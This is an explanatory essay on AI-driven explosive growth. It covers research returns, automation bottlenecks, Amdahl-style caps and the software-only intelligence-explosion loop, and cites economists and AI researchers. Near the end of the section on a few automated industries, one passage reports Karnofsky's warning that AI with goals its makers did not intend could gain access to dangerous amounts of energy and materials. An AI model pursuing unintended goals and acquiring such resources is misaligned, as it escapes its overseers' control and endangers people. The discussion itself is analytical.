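Research productivity fell faster in semiconductors than in the economy as a whole, yet semiconductors have by far the highest *r*. Chipmakers greatly increased their research effort, and transistor density doubled about five times for each doubling of effort. A different λ would hardly change these values of *r*, because the growth rates of effort and technology fix the ratio λ/β, so a lower λ would mean a lower β. The results are therefore consistent with acceleration in the technologies that matter most to AI. The value of *r* for AI research itself has to be estimated separately, since neither chips nor corn is a close substitute for it.

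The figure for the whole economy is much less encouraging. Suppose PASTA multiplied research effort by ten and effort then stayed constant. With λ at 1, technology would at first grow ten times as fast, at about 15% a year instead of 1.5%. But with β at 3.4, each doubling of technology divides its growth rate by more than ten. After roughly 19 years, technology would have doubled and its growth rate would be back to about where it started, so the world would have gained decades of progress but no lasting acceleration.

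To avoid this, research effort has to keep growing. If it doubled every year, technology would eventually grow at about 20% a year, even with the β of 3.4. A human population can't double every year, but a population of AI systems could for as long as their owners kept adding chips and making the software more efficient. Explosive growth could then last for some time without being self-sustaining.

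Fort and colleagues dispute how Bloom and colleagues measured ideas. Bloom and colleagues inferred the supply of ideas from growth, assuming that a given flow of ideas always produces the same growth. Fort and colleagues instead counted patents and found that patents per research dollar had risen since the 1970s. The increases were similar for patents that other firms cited and for patents that broke new ground. Their sample covered all private US employers, but patents per research dollar did fall among the listed firms that many earlier economists had relied on. The link between a firm's patents and its productivity growth had not weakened, but the growth that patents did not explain had declined.

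If Fort and colleagues are right, a large AI workforce would not run out of ideas as quickly as the aggregate β suggests, but something other than a shortage of ideas has held growth down, and more researchers would not necessarily remove it. They mention regulation and market structure as possible causes, and also the chance that firms now learn less from each other's inventions. Patents are an imperfect count of ideas, and the most valuable ideas may be ones nobody patents, so it seems too early to set aside the results of Bloom and colleagues. Both sets of results make it risky to forecast economic growth from the number of researchers alone.

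### Reinvesting output in machines

The examples so far either hold the stock of chips fixed or let it grow for reasons outside the model. But a richer economy would buy more chips, along with power stations and factories. Most technologies can increase research effort only through this kind of spending. A more efficient way to run AI systems directly adds to the number of AI researchers, whereas a better heart drug can add to it only by raising output, some of which then pays for more machines.

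Aghion, Jones and Jones begin *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with a model by the economist Joseph Zeira that shows how reinvestment multiplies growth. In the model, machines do the automated tasks in production and people do the rest. If α is the automated share and technology grows at a rate *g*, output per person grows in the long run at *g*/(1 − α). Better technology raises output, part of the extra output goes into more machines, and these raise output again. When technology grows by 1% a year, output per person grows by 1.5% if machines do a third of the work, by 10% if they do 90% and by 33% if they do 97%.

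At full automation the formula no longer applies, because it would require dividing by zero. Output is then proportional to the number of machines, and a shortage of workers no longer slows growth as machines accumulate. Suppose the machines are worth three years of output, the economy invests a quarter of its output and 5% of the machines wear out each year. The stock of machines and output then both grow by 3.3% a year. If technology doubles, each machine produces twice as much and growth rises to 11.7%. A second doubling raises it to 28.3%. In this calculation, growth keeps rising as long as technology keeps improving, even if *r* is not above 1.

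In an intermediate case, machines account for a share α of production and the rest depends on something fixed, such as land or the number of people. If the economy spends a constant share of its output on AI researchers, research effort grows in proportion to output, and output grows 1/(1 − α) times as fast as technology. The Jones equation then implies that growth accelerates when *r* is above 1 − α, rather than above 1. If α is 0.8, *r* only has to exceed 0.2, and even the figure for the US economy from Bloom and colleagues is higher than that.

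Past the threshold, growth would eventually accelerate, but perhaps not soon enough for people to call it an explosion. With λ at 1, β at 3.4 and α at 0.8, each doubling of technology would roughly triple the growth rate. But if technology started out growing at today's 1.5% a year, the first doubling would take about 28 years. A sudden increase in research effort at the start would shorten that time.

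In his study for Coefficient Giving, Davidson found the same pattern in a wide range of growth models. Many of these models were designed to explain the steady growth of the last century, yet they typically predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers very effectively. Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also find explosive growth plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, though they think high confidence is not yet warranted.

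Under Zeira's formula, growth should have risen as automation advanced throughout the 20th century, but Aghion, Jones and Jones point out that it stayed roughly constant. Perhaps people invented new tasks for workers as quickly as they automated the old ones. Or perhaps automated goods became so cheap that the economy spent a growing share of its money on whatever had not been automated. The second explanation is a problem for the threshold of 1 − α, which holds only if the importance of the fixed factor never rises, and it raises the question of bottlenecks.

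### The long-run record

Before the demographic transition, population growth made research effort rise with technology, creating a feedback loop similar to the one AI researchers would create. Ord describes how Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 with population estimates going back a million years. Kremer found that the population's percentage growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size. His equations produce a hyperbola, the same kind of curve as in the example with *r* above 1.

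Farming needs land, and people could not make more of it, so the relevant threshold was lower than 1. If land accounted for a quarter of output, growth would have accelerated with any *r* above 0.25. This would reconcile the long acceleration with the modern estimate of about 0.3, although there is no particular reason to think *r* has stayed the same since farming began.

David Roodman's curve, fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, reaches infinity by 2047. In the data he used, growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in about 5000 BCE, 0.3% in about 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. If the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% a year within a few decades.

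The 2047 date deserves little weight. Early figures for world output, such as the one for 5000 BCE, are reconstructions rather than measurements. More fundamentally, extending the curve to 2047 assumes that the loop still works, but the demographic transition broke it. If AI restored the loop, the date would depend on when that happened, which can't be predicted from the curve.

History supports the mechanism better. Theories based on the loop imply that growth should accelerate while more output leads to more people and stop accelerating when it no longer does, which is roughly what happened. But economists already knew about the demographic transition when they built these theories, so the fit is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

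The economists who answered the most comprehensive survey Davidson could find took a far more conventional view. All of them thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100, and their mean estimate was 2.1%. Davidson notes that the survey gave them growth data only for the 20th century and did not ask them to consider advanced AI. The economists also rated their own expertise at about six out of ten. Their answers are reasonable evidence about growth if nothing unusual happens, but they provide little evidence about what would follow from PASTA.

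### Research or broad automation?

Researchers at Epoch AI argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value would come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than research. If so, Karnofsky's emphasis on science may be misplaced even if his forecast of explosive growth is correct.

There are good reasons for this view. Research employs a small share of the workforce, so even a perfect substitute for scientists would leave most paid work unchanged. The reinvestment loop works through ordinary production, in which machines produce output that is used to buy more machines. It becomes powerful when machines can drive lorries, build houses and staff factories. AI that could only do research would raise output only after someone turned its discoveries into products, whereas AI that could do most jobs would raise output as soon as companies put it to work.

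Growth accounting gives the view some support. In *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti attributed about half of past economic growth to automation. The gains came from moving tasks from people, who improved slowly, to machines, which kept getting better. In their paper *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they estimate that machines' productivity on individual tasks has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers'.

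The best reply is that machines improved because engineers and scientists designed better ones, so the half of growth that came from automation also depended on research. Without new ideas, an economy could build more of its existing robots, but they would not become cheaper or more capable. Research's share of past growth also reflects how many researchers there were, so it would be a poor guide to what research could achieve if the effort rose a thousandfold.

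It also matters whether research or other work is automated first. AI can't do most physical work until someone develops cheap, dependable robots, and automated research might be the quickest way to get them. In that case, broad automation would produce most of the value, and automated research would determine when it arrived. But AI could also automate office and warehouse work first, while scientists still chose the experiments. The order depends on which kind of work is easier to automate, and growth theory cannot settle that.

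The dispute is therefore more about how explosive growth would come about than about whether it would. The two loops strengthen each other, since research makes machines more productive and production pays for more research. PASTA as Karnofsky defines it would probably drive both, because AI that can do everything scientists and engineers do could presumably learn a large part of other work. The objection matters more for anyone watching for early signs, because the acceleration would show up first in investment and output across ordinary industries if Epoch AI's researchers are right, and in the pace of discovery if Karnofsky is.

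Jones has spent three decades studying why ideas get harder to find. In *AI and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers machines that can perform every task a human can. US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years, but he thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence would raise that rate. He also expects the tasks that remain hard to automate to slow the acceleration. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) draws on his reasons to predict only a small effect on total growth in the medium term, even if AI itself continues to improve very quickly.

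## Why almost full automation may not be enough

Karnofsky's October 2021 post *Weak point in "most important century"* discusses what he considered the weakest point of his series. He still held that growth would explode if AI could automate everything science needs. But AI might automate only 99% of it, and the remaining 1% could then limit the pace of progress. AI systems might be able to propose experiments but not run them, or run them but not get regulatory clearance. Even AI that could do everything a human scientist does might have to wait for the results of real-world experiments.

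Karnofsky thought this objection was about right. He thought people could keep only a small set of the tasks. He conceded that he had not spelled out how each activity, including waiting for experiments to finish, could become fast enough, and he hoped that someone eventually would. The objection also affects forecasts, because experts surveyed about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive may be picturing something slightly less capable, with far smaller effects.

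### The arithmetic of a bottleneck

Suppose a research project takes 100 weeks and its steps follow one another. If AI speeds up 99 of those weeks 1,000-fold, they take about 17 hours, but the other week still takes a week, so the whole project is about 91 times faster. If AI can speed up only 90 of the weeks, the project takes just over ten weeks, which is about ten times faster. Infinitely fast AI would raise these figures to no more than 100 and 10. Computer scientists use the same calculation, called Amdahl's law, to work out how much faster a program runs when only part of it is sped up.

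Research is less rigid than a fixed sequence of steps. A team with unlimited simulations might need fewer experiments, for example. Economists measure how well one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is below 1, the kinds of work depend on each other, and the scarcest one matters most. If human work has a weight of *h* and stays constant while automated work grows *M*-fold, output changes by this multiple:

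[*h* + (1 − *h*) × *M*<sup>ρ</sup>]<sup>1/ρ</sup>, where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so the term with *M* shrinks towards zero as automated work grows. Output can rise by at most a factor of *h*<sup>1/ρ</sup>. If the human share is 1% and σ is 1/2, ρ is −1 and the cap is 100, the same as under Amdahl's law. With the same human share and a σ of 1/3, ρ is −2 and the cap is 10.

| Elasticity (σ) | Cap with a 10% human share | Cap with a 1% human share | Cap with a 1% human share if all the researchers move to it |
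|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1/3 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/5 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 316 |

The last column allows for people changing jobs. If researchers were spread evenly over all tasks and AI took over 99% of them, the remaining 1% could have 100 times as many people as before. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, includes this effect. Its bottlenecks are relatively weak when workers move freely to the tasks AI cannot do, and stronger when they move slowly. But extra people help only with work they can share. A hundred technicians can run more experiments than one, but they can't make a cell culture grow faster, so the smaller caps apply to waiting time.

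The caps are very sensitive to σ. *Explosive growth from AI automation* cites estimates between 0.45 and 0.87 for how well capital and labour substitute for each other in the US economy. With a 1% human share and nobody changing jobs, the low estimate implies a cap of about 43, while the high one implies a cap of more than 20 trillion, which is effectively no limit. Neither estimate was made for the steps of a research project, and without a good value of σ for those steps, we can't infer much about the cap from the 1% share.

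Even if output is capped, it can grow explosively before it reaches the cap. For example, if output stopped rising after a tenfold increase over eight years, it would still have grown by about 33% a year during that period. *Explosive growth from AI automation* therefore distinguishes a one-time rise in the level of output from a permanent rise in its growth rate.

### How strong are bottlenecks in research?

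Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University who co-wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this reasoning to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He modelled a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines, including microscopes and centrifuges as well as computers. How much AI speeds up the laboratory depends on the share of tasks machines can do, how well they do them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

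His main examples use an elasticity of 1/2 and assume that machines start with a third of the spending. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If AI did just half of those machine tasks, and equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators did the rest, even infinitely capable AI would make progress only 1.44 times as fast.

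Taking over human tasks matters much more. If machines were infinitely good at everything they did and AI took over a quarter of the human tasks, progress could be up to four times as fast. If it took over 90%, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. Benjamin Jones counts AI as transformative if it makes progress ten times as fast. To do that, it would have to take over roughly half of the human research tasks. If it took over 60%, machines would have to become about 100 times as productive to reach that threshold, and if it took over 80%, about ten times.

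This requirement is much less demanding than 99% because, once automated work is almost free, the laboratory can spend nearly all its budget on the tasks that still need people. The model takes wages as given, which is reasonable for one laboratory. But if every laboratory wanted the same few specialists, their wages would rise and the extra money would buy less. The model also omits steps that take a fixed amount of time regardless of spending, so the 225-fold limit is probably too optimistic for fields that depend on slow experiments.

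Some evidence supports the elasticity of 1/2. Benjamin Jones draws on his earlier study with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found strong bottlenecks across hundreds of scientific and technological fields, with the median field close to this value. That study varied the people on a team, not the machines, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. Past automation also suggests that bottlenecks are strong. Jones's computer can finish a matrix calculation in a minute that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the understanding of economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

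How much AI could speed up research also depends on the field. Thinking makes up nearly all the work in pure mathematics and software design, so very capable AI could speed them up enormously. Drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments. AI research is closer to software design, although compute limits its experiments.

### What intelligence cannot speed up

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, tried to work out these limits for biology. He imagined millions of copies of an AI system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He proposed asking how much being smarter helps with each task, and how soon. The limits he listed were the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and other human constraints, and the laws of physics.

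Experiments on cells can take days or weeks, those on animals months, and those on people years. Running many at once helps only when they don't depend on each other. If a project needs ten rounds of month-long experiments, and each round builds on the last, it takes ten months no matter how many laboratories work on it. AI could still shorten the project by choosing experiments well enough to need fewer rounds. Eventually, it might also develop laboratory tests that replace experiments on live animals.

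Amodei guessed that such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He reasoned that perhaps one major discovery a year, often a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the progress in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than lengthy searching. Many could have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about the bacterial system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years or so to realise that it could edit genes in general. He doubted that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time.

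If the steps run in sequence, a tenfold speed-up corresponds to a case where about a tenth of the present time cannot be compressed. Amodei's evidence for a figure of that size is thin. He looked at ideas that succeeded, which can easily seem overdue in hindsight, but not at promising ones that failed in the laboratory. He also runs a company that sells AI. Others think he is too cautious. In a discussion on the online forum LessWrong, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one participant doubted that anyone could be confident there was no way to speed up or get around most of these bottlenecks.

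### Clinical trials and equipment

In drug development, faster design saves little time when testing takes most of it. Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the virus's genome being published. The first volunteer received a dose in mid-March, a trial of about 30,000 people began in late July, and US regulators authorised the vaccine for emergency use on 18 December. An AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved a few days out of eleven months.

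The COVID mRNA vaccines were approved exceptionally fast, in nine months by Amodei's count, but he thinks about two months would arguably have been enough. Ordinary trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy and partly because most new drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs is roughly proportional to the inverse square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Amodei argues that if AI designed much better drugs, development might take about a year from start to finish, and companies could test many drugs at once.

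Larger effects make it easier to see that a drug works, but they don't reveal a side effect that takes five years to appear. Drugs against ageing are especially hard to test quickly because their benefits take decades to show. Researchers would need an early measurement that reliably predicts the later result, and finding one would also take experiments. Amodei's one-year figure is therefore plausible for a drug with a large, quick benefit, but less so for medicine as a whole.

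Equipment and materials also limit research. Particle physicists have many theories but too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, unless they sped up the construction of a bigger accelerator. About a third of research spending in the US and other rich countries goes on things other than labour, much of it on buildings and materials, according to figures that Benjamin Jones cites. AI could design better instruments, but someone would still have to make and install them. Money can relieve this bottleneck more easily than it can shorten a five-year study, provided factories have spare capacity.

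### Regulation, trust and the choice of problems

Regulation is a limit that people choose, so it could loosen quickly or last indefinitely. Amodei cites nuclear power, supersonic flight and lifts as technologies that worked but achieved less than they might have because of rules or misplaced fears. AI can prepare an application in minutes, but the time an agency takes to decide depends on its staff and the evidence the law requires. A government could let AI review applications too, but it would then have to trust AI with the decision, which is a separate difficulty.

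Karnofsky allowed that AI might match people intellectually and still be unable to do key tasks because people don't instinctively trust it. Checking its work can then become the bottleneck. If a scientist takes 20 days to produce a result and one day to check it, AI that produces results instantly still leaves the day of checking. The scientist's output of checked results can therefore rise by at most a factor of 21. Checking is harder in some subjects than in others. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, point out that in mathematics and program search, a computer can often verify a candidate solution immediately, using almost no resources. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive and gives only part of the answer. Those tests would still have to be run even if people trusted the AI enough to skip checking its work themselves.

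Choosing what to study takes little time, but the rest of the research depends on it. Charles Jones, in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Scientists would also choose the experiments in the form of research that Zitnik and colleagues envisage. However, no law of nature requires people to make these choices. If AI learned to choose as well as the best scientists, this bottleneck would disappear at once, but experiments would still be slow.

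### Weak links across the economy

Charles Jones calls such bottlenecks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest one. In Jones and Tonetti's model, every task is essential, so output stays finite even if most tasks are done in infinite amounts. Their accounts of the US economy suggest that 87% of productivity growth since 1950 would have disappeared if businesses had used machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, even with the machines improving as they did in reality. Most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks, which agrees with what Benjamin Jones found for research.

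Jones and Tonetti then projected the model forwards, with AI gradually automating the production of both goods and ideas. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. This happens only once machines have taken over the last weak links.

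These dates are much less solid than the mechanism. Jones and Tonetti call their numbers preliminary. They estimated which tasks businesses had automated in each year by asking ChatGPT, a step they call "heroic". Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) also disputes the assumption that hard tasks will continue to be automated slowly, as they have been for a century. Each past machine did a few things, but a sufficiently general AI could take over many of the remaining tasks at once. According to the post, the slow growth comes almost entirely from the low elasticity, which it puts at 0.2, and the elasticity stops mattering once AI can do the weak links too.

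Human research tasks would not be weak links for PASTA, so the projections are more informative about the years before it. They suggest that an economy could pass through 80% or 90% automation with growth only a little above normal, and that growth after that depends on the speed of the final steps. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reports a similar result from a recent growth model, in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

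### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect the final steps to be slow. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained tools under human control. They expect AI's transformative effects to take decades because inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them happen at different speeds. In an example from Narayanan's slides on the paper, a language model is a method, a code editor that uses one is a product, and individuals making simple apps with that editor are an early stage of adoption.

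His historical cases include the electrification of factories. Owners who simply replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came after they rebuilt their factories around many small motors and reorganised the work, which took decades. Self-driving cars are a more recent case. A car that drives well in a demonstration may still be years from being reliable enough for ordinary streets.

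Narayanan and Kapoor place many of the limits outside the AI systems, unlike Jones and Tonetti, who model tasks that machines can't yet do well. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they apply this even to AI that improves itself. They argue that benefits and risks arise when people deploy a system, so faster progress in the laboratory would not remove the delays outside it. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* (2025) describes the progress Narayanan and Kapoor expect as a feedback loop between research and real-world use. In this view, a laboratory working in isolation would miss the lessons from use, so even its research would eventually slow.

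This argument is strong for hospitals, schools and public transport, where failures hurt people and organisations have to change their routines. It is weaker for research inside a single company, which can adopt its own tools without persuading the public. The comparison with electricity is also incomplete, because people had to work out how to reorganise factories, whereas PASTA could do the redesign itself. It still could not make a workforce retrain overnight or a government change its laws. Narayanan and Kapoor also think that many limits on AI *should* lie outside the systems, so their view is partly a recommendation. Whether governments and companies keep those limits in place is a political question, and the history of electricity is not enough to settle it.

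### Would a few automated industries be enough?

Karnofsky responded to the 99% problem by arguing that full automation need not cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to keep improving computers, solar panels, mining and manufacturing robots, and space probes that could build more computers where energy and metal are abundant. Robots would build solar panels, which would power more robots, and chips, which would run more AI. Energy, materials and computing power could then grow explosively even if medicine did not.

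This would avoid several of the bottlenecks. A new motor or chip needs no clinical trial, and a company could use its own robots without waiting for millions of customers to change their habits. Engineers can also often test a component in days or months. However, making chips requires purified chemicals and extremely precise machines, and mines and solar farms need land, permits and repairs. Each of these involves many tasks, so the last 1% that isn't automated can limit progress within the loop too.

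Suppose that making a robot takes 100 hours of human work and automation cuts this to one hour. A fixed workforce could then make 100 times as many robots a year, but production would then stop growing. If no human work remained, the number of robots could keep growing for as long as materials and energy lasted. The growth rate would depend on how long the whole system, including the mines and power plants, takes to copy itself. If that took two years, the system would grow by about 41% a year. If it took ten, it would grow by about 7%. Karnofsky does not estimate this time, so his reply shows how the loop could work but not that growth would be explosive.

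Even a fast loop might not bring explosive growth to the whole economy. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck" in which slow tasks hold back each line of research, and industries that improve slowly hold back total productivity. A world with a thousand times as much computing power would still have ordinary hospitals and building sites unless AI transformed those too.

But not all of Karnofsky's larger conclusions depend on total output. One was that AI with goals its makers did not intend could gain access to dangerous amounts of energy and materials, and a fast loop would be enough for that. Another was that AI might create digital people, which are computer simulations of human minds. This would also require advances in neuroscience, through virtual experiments or by learning much more from each real one, so the limits on biology would apply again. The reply therefore supports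 his warning about danger better than his forecast of faster science in general. Karnofsky still expected closer study to support his overall picture, partly because of his conversations and how well informed the people in them seemed, but he acknowledged that this was less reliable than a detailed account of which activities AI could automate.

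## The special case of AI that automates AI research

The few industries that Karnofsky hoped to automate first would still need mines and factories. AI research needs much less from the physical world beyond its data centres, because most of it consists of writing code, training models and measuring the results. Automating AI research alone would not amount to PASTA, but it might be the shortest route there, because the resulting better AI could then automate other sciences.

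### Why AI research may come first

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think companies may well automate AI research before most other work. The 22 authors include the neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. They point out that AI research is mostly digital and has many clear measures of success, such as how much compute a model needs to reach a given score. AI companies also have a strong commercial motive to automate it, and they have better data on their own research than anyone else. To automate chemistry, they would have to get both the records and the expertise from outside.

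Adoption would be quick too. A better AI researcher can start work at the company that trained it almost as soon as its training ends. Better chips, by contrast, take years to reach data centres because someone has to build the factories first.

### From Good to the software loop

The idea predates large-scale machine learning. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. In a passage that Ord quotes, Good reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow.

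Ord also describes computer scientist Ray Solomonoff's early attempt, in 1985, to quantify this. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and the researchers responsible are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The intervals keep halving, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

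Solomonoff's example assumes that each doubling is as easy as the last. If doublings get harder quickly enough, the process slows down, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Outside the title, they avoid the term "recursive self-improvement", which some people use for any technology that helps to improve itself and others only for one that does so without people. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or chips.

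Chan and colleagues concentrate on a loop that runs through software alone. By software they mean the data, algorithms, code and working methods that go into AI. The loop has four steps:

1. AI systems become as good as expert AI researchers, and a company runs as many of them as its chips allow.
2. These systems find software improvements, such as a training method that needs less compute.
3. The company uses the improvements to run the same systems more cheaply or to train more capable ones.
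4. The larger or more capable workforce goes back to step 2.

The AI workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10<sup>13</sup> tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, which may be optimistic.

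Software improvements would then enlarge this workforce without adding chips. The price of running a model at a given level of ability has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. If software accounted for the entire fall, the workforce would grow 100-fold in eight months to just over two years. Cheaper hardware explains part of the fall, so the true times would be longer. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow 100-fold.

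Chan and colleagues list four obstacles that could slow or stop the loop: diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and slow processes such as training runs.

### Diminishing returns

If AI does all the research, diminishing returns stop the acceleration when *r*, the returns to research effort, is below 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and compared the growth in that number with estimates of how quickly the field's software became more efficient. Their central estimates of *r* are between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% interval is about 1.1 to 3.2. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to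 2.7, so both include values at which progress would slow.

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how progress would speed up once AI did all the research. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then makes progress about 31% faster, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for training efficiency. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings take about 17 months, which is why they say the tenfold speedup would happen within about 1.5 years.

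The calculation assumes that *r* stays constant, that compute and data impose no limits, and that research effort grows in proportion to software quality. The last assumption makes sense if better software lets the same compute run more AI researchers, but it is a guess if better software makes each researcher smarter, because nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a smarter one is worth. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any jump in speed when millions of AI researchers first begin work.

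The λ of 1.40 is also suspect. It implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. They hope that *r* is still about right even if λ and β are not. With the same *r*, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 30 months if it were 0.75. The result therefore depends only weakly on λ and much more on whether *r* is above 1.

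That estimate of *r* could also be too low or too high. Counting papers misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. If the missing research grew more slowly than the research Ho and Whitfill counted, the true *r* would be higher. Chan and colleagues describe a reason it could be lower. Companies were rapidly adding compute during the years the estimates cover, and some software improvements work well only with a lot of compute. The transformer, the design behind current language models, gives much larger gains in big training runs than in small ones. If the number of chips stopped growing, *r* might turn out lower than estimated.

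If software progress became ten times as fast, AI as a whole would improve less than ten times as fast. The simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that half of recent AI progress comes from software and half from using more compute. On that assumption, if compute stopped growing, software would have to improve twice as fast to keep AI advancing at its recent pace, and tenfold faster software progress would make overall progress about five times as fast.

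### Compute for experiments

AI researchers, whether human or artificial, need compute to test their ideas. A calculation in the appendix to Ho and Whitfill's article undercuts its headline figures. From OpenAI's spending, they estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of the input to its research and labour about one-third. In a standard economic formula with those shares, ten times as many researchers with no extra compute would raise research effort only about 2.2-fold. The relevant value of *r* is then a third of the original estimate, so even 1.9 becomes about 0.6, and all their estimates fall below 1.

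That formula assumes a particular degree of substitution between researchers and compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. If companies responded by buying much more compute per employee, the two are probably good substitutes.

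They got opposite answers from two versions of the model. In the simpler one, the estimated elasticity of substitution is 2.58, so a company short of compute could largely make up for it with more or better thinking. In the other, the useful input is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. The cost of these experiments rose faster than wages because the largest models kept growing. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

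The second version practically rules out a software-only explosion. Research effort would hit a ceiling, and progress could then keep accelerating only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed human staff would have produced an explosion, which nothing in the history of AI suggests.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu's only source for research compute was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This matters most in the second version, where it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. A later estimate from Epoch AI, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went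 to experiments and other work, and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would not affect the comparison if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

Researchers could avoid the bottleneck if small experiments reliably predicted what works in large models. They already extrapolate from small models to some extent, and AI might become better at it. More efficient algorithms alone would not remove the bottleneck, because they let a company do more with each experiment but also with each full training run, so the number of full-sized experiments it can run stays the same.

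Software progress could also speed up greatly before a compute bottleneck takes hold. Davidson's post *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example with a mild bottleneck (an elasticity of about 0.83), in which unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. That speed-up could not sustain itself, but it would still be an enormous change.

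### Training time

Training a leading model can take three months or more. A company can't learn whether a new design works at full scale until the run is over, however many AI researchers it has. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* responds that efficiency gains have historically made training runs and experiments quicker, and could continue to. If the compute needed for a given model fell by two-thirds each year, a three-month run would take one month a year later.

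The reply is sound but incomplete, because a company can't use the same gain twice. It can train an equally capable model in less time or a more capable model in the same time. Companies could also improve a finished model repeatedly with further training, which is faster than starting again. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how far either approach could go.

Ord expects generation time, the length of each round of improvement, to have some minimum. Rewriting the program that surrounds a model takes seconds, but it affects only a small part of what makes AI better at research, so he doubts that such a quick loop would get far on its own. He finds it plausible that progress would accelerate only during the transition from human to machine speed, then continue at a fast, steady rate, and finally level off as the technology approaches its limits, though AI could advance a very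 long way before then.

### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

The estimates of *r* describe what happens once AI does all the research, but the last few tasks might take a long time to automate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the period before full automation. It distinguishes capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of research a given amount of compute produces on those tasks. Simpler models combine the two, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace the world's best AI researcher.

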